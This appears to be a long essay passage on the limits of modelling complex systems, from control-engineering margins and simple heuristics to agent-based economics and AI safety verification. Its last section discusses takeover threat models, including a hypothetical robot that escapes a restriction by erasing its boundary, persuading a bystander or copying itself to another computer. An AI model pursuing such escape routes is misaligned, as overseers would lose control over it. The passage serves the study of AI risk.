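Engineers might try to avoid these drawbacks by calculating the best possible controller. The standard method by the 1970s, called LQG, takes a linear model with random noise in the system and its sensors, and finds the controller that minimizes a combined total of errors and control effort. When the controller can measure every variable directly, the optimal design is certain to tolerate at least a factor-of-two error in how strongly the system responds. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margin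 is guaranteed when the controller has to estimate some variables from noisy measurements.

Doyle proved this with a system of two variables whose controls act m times as strongly as the model assumes, so that m = 1 means a perfect model. The system is stable only if m is below 1 + 1/(df), where d grows with the amount of noise the designer expects in the system and f grows with the weight the designer gives to accuracy. With the noise and the weight both set to 1, d and f are about 4.24, and the system becomes unstable if the controls are 5.6 per cent stronger than modelled. With both set to 10,000, an error of 0.01 per cent is enough. Both controllers are optimal, but allowing for noise in their design doesn't protect them against a wrong model. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design, and suggested that they could regain some robustness by giving up some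 optimality.

Even a controller designed with margins in mind can't reduce disturbances at every frequency. Engineers measure its success by the sensitivity S = 1/(1 + P₀K), which compares the effect of a disturbance with control to its effect without. If S has a size of 0.1 at some frequency, the controller removes 90 per cent of the disturbance, and if the size is above 1, the controller makes it worse. For a system that is stable on its own, a result named after the engineer Hendrik Bode says that

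∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0.

Reducing sensitivity at some frequencies therefore increases it at others. If the uncontrolled system is unstable, the total is positive and the tradeoff is worse. Stein (2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture, compares the designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

*Bode Integral* (Frazzoli, 2011) gives the exact conditions, which include a loop response that fades fast enough at high frequencies. The tank with an instant gauge doesn't meet them, so in that model the controller reduces every disturbance. With a real gauge, it no longer does. With a half-second delay and K = 2, the tank is stable, but the controller roughly triples disturbances that repeat about every 2.3 seconds. With K = 1, it enlarges the disturbances it amplifies most by about 60 per cent. Someone who has to keep the water below the rim should therefore check how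 much the controller enlarges disturbances, as well as whether the tank is stable.

Stein applies Bode's integral to the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. It was so unstable at low speeds that, without control, a small tilt of the nose would double in about 0.12 seconds. Because the fuselage bent and the computers took time between readings, the designers couldn't trust their model above about 40 radians per second. Stein uses these facts and the speed of response the aircraft needed to derive a best possible phase margin of about 35 degrees, or a tenth of a cycle, which is below the military standard of 45. This very rough calculation shows a limit that several design teams using advanced software didn't notice until late in their work. The aircraft flew with an exemption from the standard and completed 374 test flights without incident.

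### Disturbances nobody designed for

The X-29's margins applied to small disturbances. Linear models leave out the limits on how far and how fast a control surface can move, and Stein stresses that a controller with limited power can stabilise an unstable system only up to a certain size of disturbance. Beyond that size, even full control effort cannot keep the system stable. A prototype of the Saab Gripen, an unstable fighter aircraft, crashed in 1989 after its control surfaces reached these limits, and another Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons.

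A margin must also be hard for people to remove. At low power, the Chernobyl reactor had a dangerous feedback in which more steam strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. The operating rules therefore forbade sustained running below 700 megawatts of heat. On the night of the accident, the operators ran the reactor at about 200 megawatts and switched off automatic shutdown circuits. Stein also blames the designers for relying on written rules when reliable hardware could have enforced the limit.

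Stein's account of aircraft computers is relevant to the proposal to protect a superintelligence with a hundred layers of defence. The best electronic equipment of the time failed about once in 10,000 hours. If three identical channels vote and fail independently, the chance that two of them fail in the same hour is about 3 in 100 million. But a design error can disable all three at once, so the X-29 also had three backup channels with simpler analogue electronics. The Airbus A320 uses two brands of microprocessor, with software written by separate teams in different programming languages. Engineers therefore expect identical layers to have the same weaknesses, and make the layers different to reduce the risk.

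Margins against one kind of disturbance can weaken a system against another. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle simulate a forest on a 32-by-32 grid. A spark lands on one cell and burns any tree there, along with every tree connected to it. The planner knows where sparks usually land, and adds trees one at a time wherever they most increase the expected number left standing. The resulting forest has dense firebreaks where sparks are common and sparse ones elsewhere. More than 90 per cent of the grid can still have trees after an average fire, far more than with random planting.

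A smaller forest with round numbers shows how tuning can go wrong. Suppose 90 trees grow on the west side, where 90 per cent of the sparks land, and 90 grow on the east side. A planner with enough firebreaks for 12 blocks makes 9 blocks of 10 trees in the west and 3 blocks of 30 in the east. If every spark hits a tree, the average fire destroys 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12 trees, compared with 15 if the planner had made 12 equal blocks. But if sparks start landing equally often on both sides, the tuned forest loses an average of 20 trees per fire, while equal blocks still lose 15.

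Carlson and Doyle find the same weakness in their simulation, where large fires become common if sparks land evenly across a forest designed for a different pattern of sparks. A single tree growing in a firebreak also lets the fire through. They remedy this by accepting a slightly lower yield in exchange for more protection. They emphasise that the model doesn't represent any real forest. However, they see similar behaviour in computer networks, which can cope with the loss of a router but are extremely sensitive to software bugs. They conclude that a coarse model that accounts well for likely disturbances may be more accurate than a detailed model of a system's internal workings.

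*Highly Optimized Tolerance* leaves open how many real systems behave like this. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) goes further and treats robustness to some disturbances and fragility to others as inseparable features of complex systems. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, argue that complexity in technology and biology exists mainly to provide robustness but can itself cause fragility. Lloyd, in *Learning How to Control Complex Systems*, gives the example of a car engine run by a microprocessor, which is efficient and reliable but hard to fix when it breaks down.

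### Modelling one part alone

Engineers can test a gauge or an aircraft to find out how wrong their model is. This is harder with a model of one industry, which leaves out the rest of the economy. Richardson and colleagues argued that everything in a complex system connects to everything else, but Simon argued that most of the connections are weak.

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, analyse what they call nearly decomposable systems, whose parts form groups with strong effects inside each group and weak effects between groups. Their example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, thick walls between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Suppose temperature differences between cubicles in the same room halve every hour, and differences between rooms halve every two days. After six hours, less than 2 per cent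 of the difference between cubicles remains, but about 92 per cent of the difference between rooms does.

Ando and Simon proved that systems of this kind behave in two stages. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, the rooms affect one another only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough. What a model can safely leave out therefore depends on how far ahead it forecasts. A forecast for the next few hours can leave out the other rooms, while a forecast for the next week has to include them but can leave out the cubicles.

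In the 1962 essay that defined complex systems, Simon admitted that near-decomposability is rare among the systems one could describe mathematically, but thought it common in nature. For example, the price of a commodity depends mainly on the prices and quantities of a few others, although household consumption affects most industries and needs separate treatment. Simon also noted that this evidence might be biased, because systems without this structure might be too hard for us to understand or even notice.

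*Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that nonlinearity makes it hard to separate the influences of connected subsystems, since small differences can have large results. The theorem does assume that effects add up in proportion to their causes. That can fail at a threshold, as when a little heat leaking through a wall sets off a sprinkler. I would not reject near-decomposability for this reason, but anyone who relies on it should check for such thresholds within the expected range of conditions.

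Braess's road network shows that a model's structure can also fail because an action creates a connection the model left out. The two original routes had no road in common until the city built the link, after which drivers from both used the same narrow stretches.

### Protection without prediction

In *How to tame a complex system*, published by The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford extends the engineers' view to society as a whole. Crawford accepts that people can't predict the weather far ahead or control it much, but argues that this matters much less than it once did. Farmers irrigate their fields and breed crops that tolerate a range of temperatures. Builders insulate houses and design bridges for many kinds of weather. A few days' warning lets people leave a city before a hurricane arrives.

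Crawford makes a similar case about disease. Nobody can predict which germs will land on a surgeon's scalpel, but heating it in an autoclave will kill them. Almost all pathogens reach people by a few routes, such as food, water, air and insect bites, so sanitation can block many diseases at once without a model of how each one spreads. Deaths from infectious disease have fallen by orders of magnitude, although new pandemics still occur. The fall in deaths is good evidence against the general claim that acting on simplified models causes harm, because people achieved it with very incomplete models of a system that evolves.

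Crawford also states the condition on which the argument depends. A system must have "known variability", though it doesn't have to be perfectly predictable. One of the examples is a levee higher than a 100-year flood, a level with a 1 per cent chance of being reached or exceeded in any year. Even if that 1 per cent is right, a flood has a 39 per cent chance of reaching or exceeding the top of a levee of exactly that height at least once in 50 years. If conditions change and the yearly chance rises to 4 per cent, the 50-year chance rises to 87 per cent. The builders can add height, but they need to know the new range of floods to decide how much.

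People can also increase the possible damage even if the range of floods stays the same. Carlson and Doyle cite a report attributing rising losses from natural disasters to the growing number of people and buildings in dangerous places. A levee designer may get the water level right and still underestimate the harm from a breach if a town has grown up behind the levee.

Krakauer (2019), in *Emergent Engineering*, doubts that classical engineering suits complex systems at all. Krakauer argues that it relies on well-understood principles, nearly faultless components, predictable linear behaviour, and parts that don't adapt, and that complex systems violate nearly all of these assumptions. Krakauer contrasts the Moon landings with the war on cancer, where about $100 billion of research has brought rather modest gains from biomedical engineering. This description of engineering is unfair to robust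 control, whose practitioners assume that their models are wrong and build reliable systems from unreliable parts. But Krakauer is right that adaptation is a problem for them, because an adapting system can move outside the range they designed for.

Krakauer recommends working with adaptation by changing incentives and aiming for an acceptable range of outcomes. Krakauer gives vaccines as an example, because the immune system provides most of the protection. Crawford also counts vaccines as a success. They agree more in practice than their theories suggest, but Krakauer's point about adaptation explains why some margins last longer than others. Bacteria have evolved resistance to antibiotics, so a dose that once left a comfortable margin may no longer be enough. An autoclave's margin has lasted better because it runs far hotter than almost any germ can survive.

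## The view that simple models are safer than detailed ones

Control engineers tolerate rough models because feedback can correct the errors. Some psychologists and statisticians go further. They argue that a simple model often makes smaller errors than a detailed one when data are scarce, and that people can check it more easily before relying on it. If they are right, adding detail can make a model more dangerous to act on.

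### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain how less detail can mean more accuracy by splitting a model's expected squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

If a modeller fits the same kind of model many times, each time to a fresh sample of data, the fitted models will differ. Bias is the gap between their average and the truth, variance is how widely they scatter around that average, and noise is the variation that no model could predict. Leaving detail out of a model tends to increase bias. Adding detail gives the modeller more quantities to estimate from the same data, so accidents of the sample affect the result more, and variance rises.

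Suppose a planner wants to predict rush-hour delays on 20 streets, using four days of records from each. The true average delay is 9 minutes on ten of the streets and 11 minutes on the other ten, and each street's delay varies independently from day to day with a variance of 16 (a standard deviation of 4 minutes). A model's expected squared error is its squared bias, plus the variance of its estimate, plus this day-to-day variance. A detailed model estimates a separate average for each street. It has no bias, and the variance of its estimate is 16/4 = 4, so its expected squared error is 0 + 4 + 16 = 20. A simple model uses one average for all 20 streets. It is off by about a minute on every street, so its squared bias is 1, but its estimate uses all 80 records and has a variance of 16/80 = 0.2. Its expected squared error is 1 + 0.2 + 16 = 17.2.

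| Days of records | Detailed model's error | Crude model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.0 | 17.2 |
| 8 | 18.0 | 17.1 |
| 16 | 17.0 | 17.05 |
| 100 | 16.2 | 17.0 |

The crude model predicts better for the first 15 days, even though its main assumption, that all the streets are alike, is false. From then on, the detailed model predicts better.

Gigerenzer and Brighton find the same pattern in London's daily temperatures for the year 2000. They fitted curves of varying flexibility to samples of 30 days. More flexible curves matched the sample better, but a fairly stiff one (a polynomial of degree 4) best predicted the other days. In an artificial version, where they knew the true curve had degree 3, a degree-2 curve predicted better than a degree-10 curve, although only the degree-10 curve could match the true curve.

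A crude model can also succeed because the system's behaviour doesn't depend on the omitted detail. Paola and Voller (2014), in *Reduced Complexity Modeling (RCM)*, point out that the large-scale behaviour of some rivers, deltas and eroding landscapes seems not to depend on most of the fine-scale physics, so leaving that physics out adds little bias. They concede that the usual explanations for this independence are insufficient, and say that models should be judged by how well they match observations. This partly answers Cilliers's point that we never know which omissions matter, since a modeller can at least test whether they have mattered so far.

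### Rules of thumb against regression

Gigerenzer and Brighton's main evidence is a comparison of three ways to guess which of two things scores higher, such as which of two Chicago high schools has more dropouts. Multiple regression gives each clue the weight that best fits past data. Tallying counts the clues that favor each option and gives them equal weight. A rule called take-the-best goes through the clues in order of how often each has been right and stops at the first one that differs between the two schools.

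Researchers tested all three methods on 20 datasets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, using cases that had been left out of the fitting. Regression matched the known data best, but both simpler methods predicted new cases more accurately on average. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues, while the others used 7.7. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

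The result doesn't hold everywhere. Tallying does well when the outcome is hard to predict, the clues overlap, and there are no more than about ten cases per clue. Gigerenzer and Brighton also built an artificial environment in which take-the-best has no bias, and a more elaborate version of the rule still beat it. They conclude that a rule of thumb is accurate only in environments that suit it. So the case for a simple model depends on facts about the system that someone acting in unfamiliar conditions may not know.

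### Equal shares in a portfolio

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how investors should balance expected return against risk, provided they know each asset's expected return and how the returns move together. In practice, investors have to estimate both from past prices. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 models of this kind on seven sets of data against putting an equal share of the money into each asset. None did consistently better than equal shares on return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio, or the amount of trading involved.

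An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), gives an extreme example of how a small estimation error can distort a portfolio. Two assets each have an expected return of 8 per cent a year and a volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns) of 20 per cent. Their correlation is 0.99, so they are almost the same asset, and the best portfolio has half in each. Suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent instead of 8. The optimal weights are then proportional to 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91. Scaled to total 100 per cent, they become 635 per cent and −535 per cent, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first.

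An error of one percentage point in the model has produced a very large bet. The portfolio's true expected return is still 8 per cent, but its volatility has risen from 20 to 26 per cent. If the second asset gained 10 per cent and the first did not change, the optimising investor would lose 53.5 per cent, while an investor who held equal amounts of both would gain 5 per cent.

Using figures typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that the basic optimised portfolio would need more than 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to outperform an equal split among 25 assets. With 50 assets, it would need more than 6,000 months. Investors usually have 60 or 120. Most of the shortfall in performance comes from errors in estimating expected returns, and much less from errors in estimating how the assets move together.

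In DeMiguel and colleagues' comparison, optimised models sometimes beat equal shares, but not consistently. The model with the best return relative to risk was an optimised one that minimised volatility and ruled out selling borrowed assets, though its advantage over equal shares was not statistically significant. DeMiguel and colleagues say that they use equal shares as a benchmark, not a recommendation. They expect optimisation to win when there are few assets, a long record, and a true optimum far better than an equal split. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and found that equal shares were still hard to beat.

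### Predicting which banks would fail

A dog can catch a Frisbee without calculating its flight, by running so that it always sees the Frisbee at the same angle. Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, and Vasileios Madouros took this as a lesson for regulators. *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), the Bank's summary of their paper, describes their argument that the complex rules of recent decades may be a poor way to control crises.

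The rules concern capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its creditors lose anything. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio also divides capital by assets, but counts safer assets for less. Under the international rules of 1988, known as Basel I, ordinary company loans counted in full and mortgages counted at half. A bank with £5 billion of capital and £100 billion of company loans therefore had a risk-weighted ratio of 5 per cent. Swapping all the loans for mortgages would have doubled that ratio to 10 per cent and left the leverage ratio at 5 per cent. The bank would have been safer only if the weights were right, and in 2007 some mortgages turned out to be very risky.

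Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) extended Haldane and Madouros's analysis in *Taking uncertainty seriously*. They studied 116 large banks in 25 countries, 42 of which failed between 2007 and 2009, and compared 11 warning signs from the banks' 2005 and 2006 figures. Simple measures, such as the leverage ratio and the ratio of loans to deposits, often gave better warning than measures that weighted assets by risk. A decision tree with a few yes-or-no thresholds did about as well as a regression. *Bank Leverage Ratios, Risk and Competition*, which uses European and American data, also finds the leverage ratio statistically significant more often than the risk-adjusted measure.

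These 42 failures all happened in one crisis, so they are weaker evidence than 42 unrelated failures would be. Governments also rescued many of the banks, so classifying them as failures took some judgement. Because the data used the coarse risk weights from Basel I, the comparison provides little evidence about the far more complicated rules that followed.

Aikman and colleagues tested bank capital rules by simulating loan losses, using default rates on company bonds from 1920 to 2011. Under the Basel II rules of 2004, banks could estimate the chance of default themselves from as little as five years of data. A formula then turned the estimate into a capital requirement that losses should exceed only once in 1,000 years. In the simulations, losses on a typical portfolio exceeded the requirement ten times as often as that. After a few calm years, the bad years dropped out of the data, so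 the required capital fell when it might soon be needed. Under two simpler rules with fixed weights, losses never exceeded capital.

The simpler rules had an advantage because they required about 50 per cent more capital. But fixed weights still did better even when scaled down to require the same capital on average. For the riskiest loans, the banks' own estimates did better. They left too little capital in about 6 per cent of years, compared with 30 per cent under Basel I, but they required two to three times as much capital.

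The complicated method improved with more data, and about 20 years of it was enough to reach the intended failure rate. It also improved with a floor under the estimated chance of default, set at half the historical average. With the floor, capital was always sufficient for all but the riskiest class of loans, and banks generally needed less capital than under the fixed weights. For these loans, combining the complicated method with this simple limit worked best.

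### When neither kind of model predicts well

In 2017, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge, which they described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 American families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The 160 teams could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored their predictions for families whose outcomes had been withheld.

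A score of 0 meant that predictions were no better than giving every family the average, and 1 meant that they were perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the score is based on squared error, the typical error at 0.2 was only about 11 per cent smaller than when guessing the average, and at 0.05 it was 2.5 per cent smaller. A regression with four variables did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many. Three of its variables described the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

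The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. In terms of bias and variance, nearly all the remaining error behaved like noise for anyone limited to these data, so a better choice of model could remove little of it. This is a good reason to prefer the four-variable regression to a complicated model that costs more, but it doesn't show that the regression is safe. A welfare office that used either model to decide which families needed help would misjudge many of them. Salganik and colleagues advise officials to ask whether the best achievable accuracy is good enough for the purpose before asking which model achieves it.

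### Models that people can check

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin defends simple models because people can see what is in them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret and takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that a three-rule model based only on age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate.

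The secret formula also creates risks that a test of its accuracy would not reveal. If the people filling in the questionnaire get 1 per cent of its 130 entries wrong, about 73 per cent of questionnaires (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error, and a defendant is unlikely to notice. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. The three rules leave it out too, but anyone who read them would see that.

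Some developers add a second model to explain the first in simpler terms. Rudin replies that an explanation that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary, and one that matches it 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes how Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's secret model during the 2018 California wildfires. According to Rudin, machine-learning models of pollution have rated badly polluted air as safe to breathe.

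Rudin calls it a myth that models people can read must be less accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. But readable models let the team find and correct faults in the data, and the most accurate models in the end were small. The argument is most convincing for tables of meaningful variables, such as age or cable type. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks have brought major gains in recognising images, where it is harder to define a readable model.

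People may also fail to question an assumption they can see. The fixed travel times in the older traffic models were easy to see, but planners could still have relied on them and built Braess's link road.

### Where simple methods have lost their lead

Aikman and colleagues also cite a series of forecasting contests run by Spyros Makridakis, in which simple methods sometimes beat sophisticated ones that used many more variables. Those findings date from 1979 and 2000, and later contests had different results.

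The M4 contest of 2018 used 100,000 series of mostly business and economic data. The winning entry combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, an old method that averages past values and gives the recent ones more weight. It was nearly 10 per cent more accurate than a simple average of smoothing methods, while entries that used machine learning alone did worse than that average. In the M5 contest of 2020, in which teams forecast sales of Walmart products, the winning entry used machine learning alone, taking a simple average of several models. Its error was about 22 per cent lower than that of the best simple benchmark, which only 7.5 per cent of the teams beat.

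Developers have since trained large models on huge collections of series from many fields, and apply them to new series without retraining them. In 2025, Amazon researchers published fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks. Pretrained models such as Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-2.5 clearly outperformed exponential smoothing and other classical methods on these tasks. Such comparisons can overstate a pretrained model's accuracy if its training data included the test series or closely related ones. Even so, simple methods should no longer be the default choice for sales, energy demand and similar series, where plenty of related data exist.

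This doesn't contradict the argument from bias and variance, because the new models get their information from related data. The planner with 20 streets could do something similar on a small scale by predicting each street's delay as one fifth of its own average plus four fifths of the overall average. With four days of records, the expected squared error would be 17.0, lower than for either the detailed model or the crude one. Detail added error when all of it had to be estimated from a few records. The older results could still hold where related data don't help, which may be the case for the expected returns on shares or after a sudden change in the economy.

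### From prediction to action

Nearly all of this evidence measures how well models predict, and a better prediction doesn't always lead to a better choice. Suppose the planner can afford to improve one of two streets, whose true average delays are 9 and 11 minutes. After four days of records, the crude model has the lower expected error, but it gives both streets the same delay, so it can't help the planner choose between them. If delays follow a bell curve, the detailed model identifies the slower street about 76 per cent of the time. Neither model includes the drivers whom an improved street would attract.

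The leverage ratio raises the same difficulty. It was a good warning sign in 2006, when many banks were managing a different ratio, but making it binding gives banks a reason to change what they hold. If every asset requires the same capital, riskier assets offer more profit for the same amount of capital. Aikman and colleagues leave such reactions out of their simulations. According to Finadium's *Fed blog*, researchers found signs of a shift towards riskier assets in the United States from the third quarter of 2014, when regulators settled how a new leverage rule would count assets.

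The extra risk-taking that a leverage requirement encourages may be tolerable. Grill and Lang studied a large sample of banks in the European Union and concluded that banks bound by the requirement take slightly more risk, but that their extra capital more than makes up for it, leaving them more stable. They reached that conclusion by modelling how banks would respond, which the studies of bank failure did not do. Regulators have since used both kinds of measure. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* describes the leverage ratio in the current international rules as a backstop alongside the risk-weighted requirements.

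Some simple rules limit harm for reasons that have little to do with accurate prediction. An investor with equal shares in 25 assets and no debt loses at most 4 per cent of the portfolio if one asset becomes worthless, however bad the forecasts were. An investor who optimises a portfolio but is forbidden to borrow or to put more than 4 per cent into any asset has the same protection. A dog can catch a Frisbee without knowing aerodynamics because it keeps watching the Frisbee and adjusting its run, and control engineers rely on the same kind of feedback. A regulator who fixes a capital ratio also uses a simple rule, but has much less chance to correct it, because only the next crisis will show whether the ratio was high enough.

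## The view that complex systems need richer models

A few years before the 2008 financial crisis, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a fall in house prices could endanger the whole financial system. They simulated a 20 per cent fall in average house prices in FRB/US, one of the most complete economic models then available, and the model predicted that the economy would hardly suffer. Prices then fell by about 23 per cent in two years, and 5 million Americans lost their jobs. According to *当标准经济学失灵* (2026) ("When Standard Economics Fails"), an excerpt from the Chinese edition of a book by the economist J. Doyne Farmer, the model was wrong by a factor of 20. Like every other model of the time, it left out the possibility that borrowers would default. Economists knew that defaults mattered but found them too hard to include.

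On this view, effects come as a surprise because the model leaves them out, and the remedy is to include them. Edmonds and Gershenson (2013), in *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, argue that a model of a complex system has to include the interactions between the system's parts, because these help determine what each part does next. They also doubt the common advice to start with the simplest possible model and add one process at a time. For example, a modeller who tested discontent spread only by local gossip, and then social media among satisfied people, might find little effect in either case, drop both from the model and miss their combined effect.

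### Simulating the people in an economy

Farmer wants economists to use agent-based models, which simulate individual households, firms and banks and their interactions. In mainstream models, people make the best possible decisions given what they know. *Quantitative agent-based models* (Farmer, 2025) describes models in which people mostly follow rules of thumb. People selling a house, for example, ask about 5 per cent more than similar houses have sold for, and cut the price by about 10 per cent if the house hasn't sold after a month or so. A computer can apply such rules quickly, so a laptop can simulate millions of people who all differ from one another.

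Farmer and colleagues built a model of this kind for the housing market of Washington, DC, with up to 100,000 households. They set the rules for budgets, sales and loans separately, using census records, property listings and mortgage data, without looking at the price history they wanted to reproduce. The simulation ran from 1997 to 2010 and produced a bubble much like the real one, although prices peaked somewhat too early and too high. When the team kept lending rules as they had been in 1997, the bubble almost disappeared. Holding interest rates at their initial high level only made the bubble smaller. The team fed in the actual changes in lending and migration, so this was not a true forecast, but it pointed to lending rules as a cause that people could act on.

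A model can be richer without being bigger. Another of Farmer's examples has only two investors and seven equations, but it includes a feedback that much larger models left out. One investor is a bank that borrows more when prices have been calm and less when they have been volatile, as the Basel II rules recommended. In calm years the bank borrows and buys, which pushes prices up. Eventually a fall in prices forces it to sell, which pushes prices down further. If the bank is large enough, the market crashes roughly every ten years without any outside shock.

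Adding detail also lets modellers use more data. Conventional models of a whole economy have 40 or 50 adjustable quantities, which economists estimate from about 300 quarters of national statistics. Those statistics overlap so much that one of Farmer's students could compress them into about 500 bytes, less than a page of text. An agent-based model can also use records of individual households and firms. Modellers can measure many of the added details directly, which partly answers the worry about overfitting.

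Several central banks now use such models for housing policy, and the Bank of Canada uses one of the whole economy alongside its conventional models. Farmer reports that the forecasts are about as accurate as those of the best mainstream models, and leaves open whether they can be better. Matching those models is a modest achievement, because the mainstream models central banks rely on have been no more accurate than simple benchmarks beyond one quarter ahead (*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, 2026).

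### A forecast of the lockdown recession

Farmer's team made its best-known forecast early in the Covid pandemic. On 21 May 2020 they predicted that the British economy would be 21.5 per cent smaller in the second quarter of that year than at the end of 2019. The later official estimate was 22.1 per cent. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the median forecast by other institutions and financial firms was 16.6 per cent, and the Bank of England's was 30 per cent.

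Their model followed 55 industries day by day as they used up stocks, lost workers or customers, and ran short of one another's products. The hard part was deciding which shortages would stop production. Steelmakers, for instance, buy restaurant services, presumably for their canteens. If a model assumes that every industry needs all its inputs in fixed proportions, closing restaurants cuts steel output sharply. If it lets industries substitute freely, steelmakers can replace iron with energy or restaurant meals. The team asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could do without for two months, and ignored the non-essential ones.

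The forecast therefore depended on leaving things out as well as adding detail. Farmer admits that the model was in a sense "not even an agent-based model", since no agents in it make decisions. He says the team kept it as simple as possible because they had no earlier pandemic from which to estimate its parameters.

Pichler and colleagues later examined how much of their accuracy was luck. Their error for total output was only 0.6 percentage points, but their error for individual industries averaged about 14 points, so overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out in the total. They also ran 30 versions of the model, combining six estimates of the initial shock with five assumptions about inputs. Two versions predicted a fall of about 50 per cent, and most of the others were within 10 points of the actual fall. This is respectable, but a government deciding which industries to close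 would have needed the industry figures, which were much less reliable.

CovidSim, the epidemic model from Imperial College London, simulated about 70 million people individually. *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* reports that the model would have forecast the British epidemic well if its users had started with a reproduction number (the average number of people each patient infects) of about 3.5. The model's detail did not make the starting number less important. If each patient infects 3.5 others, the fifth round of infection contains 525 people for every initial case, compared with 98 if each patient infects 2.5.

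### Models in which an AI risk can appear

To study an AI risk, a researcher needs a model in which that risk could occur. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson ask what a model must include to test the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. They compare the problem to a dispute about whether a rocket pointed straight at the Moon will reach it. If someone objects that the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives, a model in which the Moon stands still cannot settle the question, however accurate it is otherwise.

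They also imagine a powerful robot that people have told to stay inside a chalk circle. A model that recorded only the robot's position and assumed it could not disobey would make the arrangement look safe. The model would have no state in which the robot rubbed out the chalk, talked a bystander into doing its errands, or copied itself to a nearby computer.

They derive several requirements from examples like these. The model must not treat human concerns as ready-made labels, such as one action called "help" and another called "harm". The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything in the model, and human extinction must be a possible outcome. The model must also include some way around the restrictions on the AI, such as other agents it can influence or effects its designers didn't know about. Many environments that researchers use to test AI fail these requirements because nothing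 in them could represent human extinction.

A rigorous analysis would also require experts to find the AI's best strategies and prove that they were close to optimal, which they can do for toy problems but not for the real world. Since each requirement seems to make a model more complicated, Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting all of them might be impossible to analyse. Experiments might require building ever more powerful AI. Existing scientific methods might then be unable to detect the danger, if there is one.

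They offer this as a possibility rather than a theorem, and suggest getting around it by dividing the question into parts and studying each with a manageable model. Simon's work on nearly decomposable systems suggests this could succeed when the system's parts affect one another only weakly. It would fail if the danger came from how the parts combine.

### Proofs about a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, are more hopeful about analysing rich models. They argue that testing alone can't rule out failures nobody has found, and propose a family of designs with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification, or at least proves an upper limit on the probability that it won't.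 For an AI that designs medicines, the specification might limit how harmful a molecule can be, and the world model would have to predict what each molecule does in the body.

The proof holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read, level 3 is cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully checked, and level 4 is models proven to follow from the laws of physics.

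Proponents of richer models don't expect to find one correct model of everything. Where evidence allows them to assign probabilities, they would use many candidate models and give more weight to those the evidence supports. Where it doesn't, they would specify a range of possibilities and require a safety proof to hold for all of them. For example, a self-driving car's world model could allow a pedestrian to take any path at any speed up to a sprint, without predicting which. This is safer than a single guess, but the range, like an engineer's safety margin, can be too wide to be practical. A car could then be proved safe only if it stayed parked.

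They also give a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the AI provably meets the specification for n steps within the model, the AI will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, the guarantee is 99.9 per cent for 1,000 steps but only about 37 per cent for a million, which an AI acting once a second would take in less than twelve days.

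The formula also needs a trustworthy value for ε, which a proof inside the model cannot supply. Engineers can measure such errors for an aircraft, but nobody can measure them for every way an AI might affect society. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a self-driving car's good test record may stop being a reliable guide to its safety if other drivers become more aggressive around it. A world model that left out this reaction would fail for the same reason.

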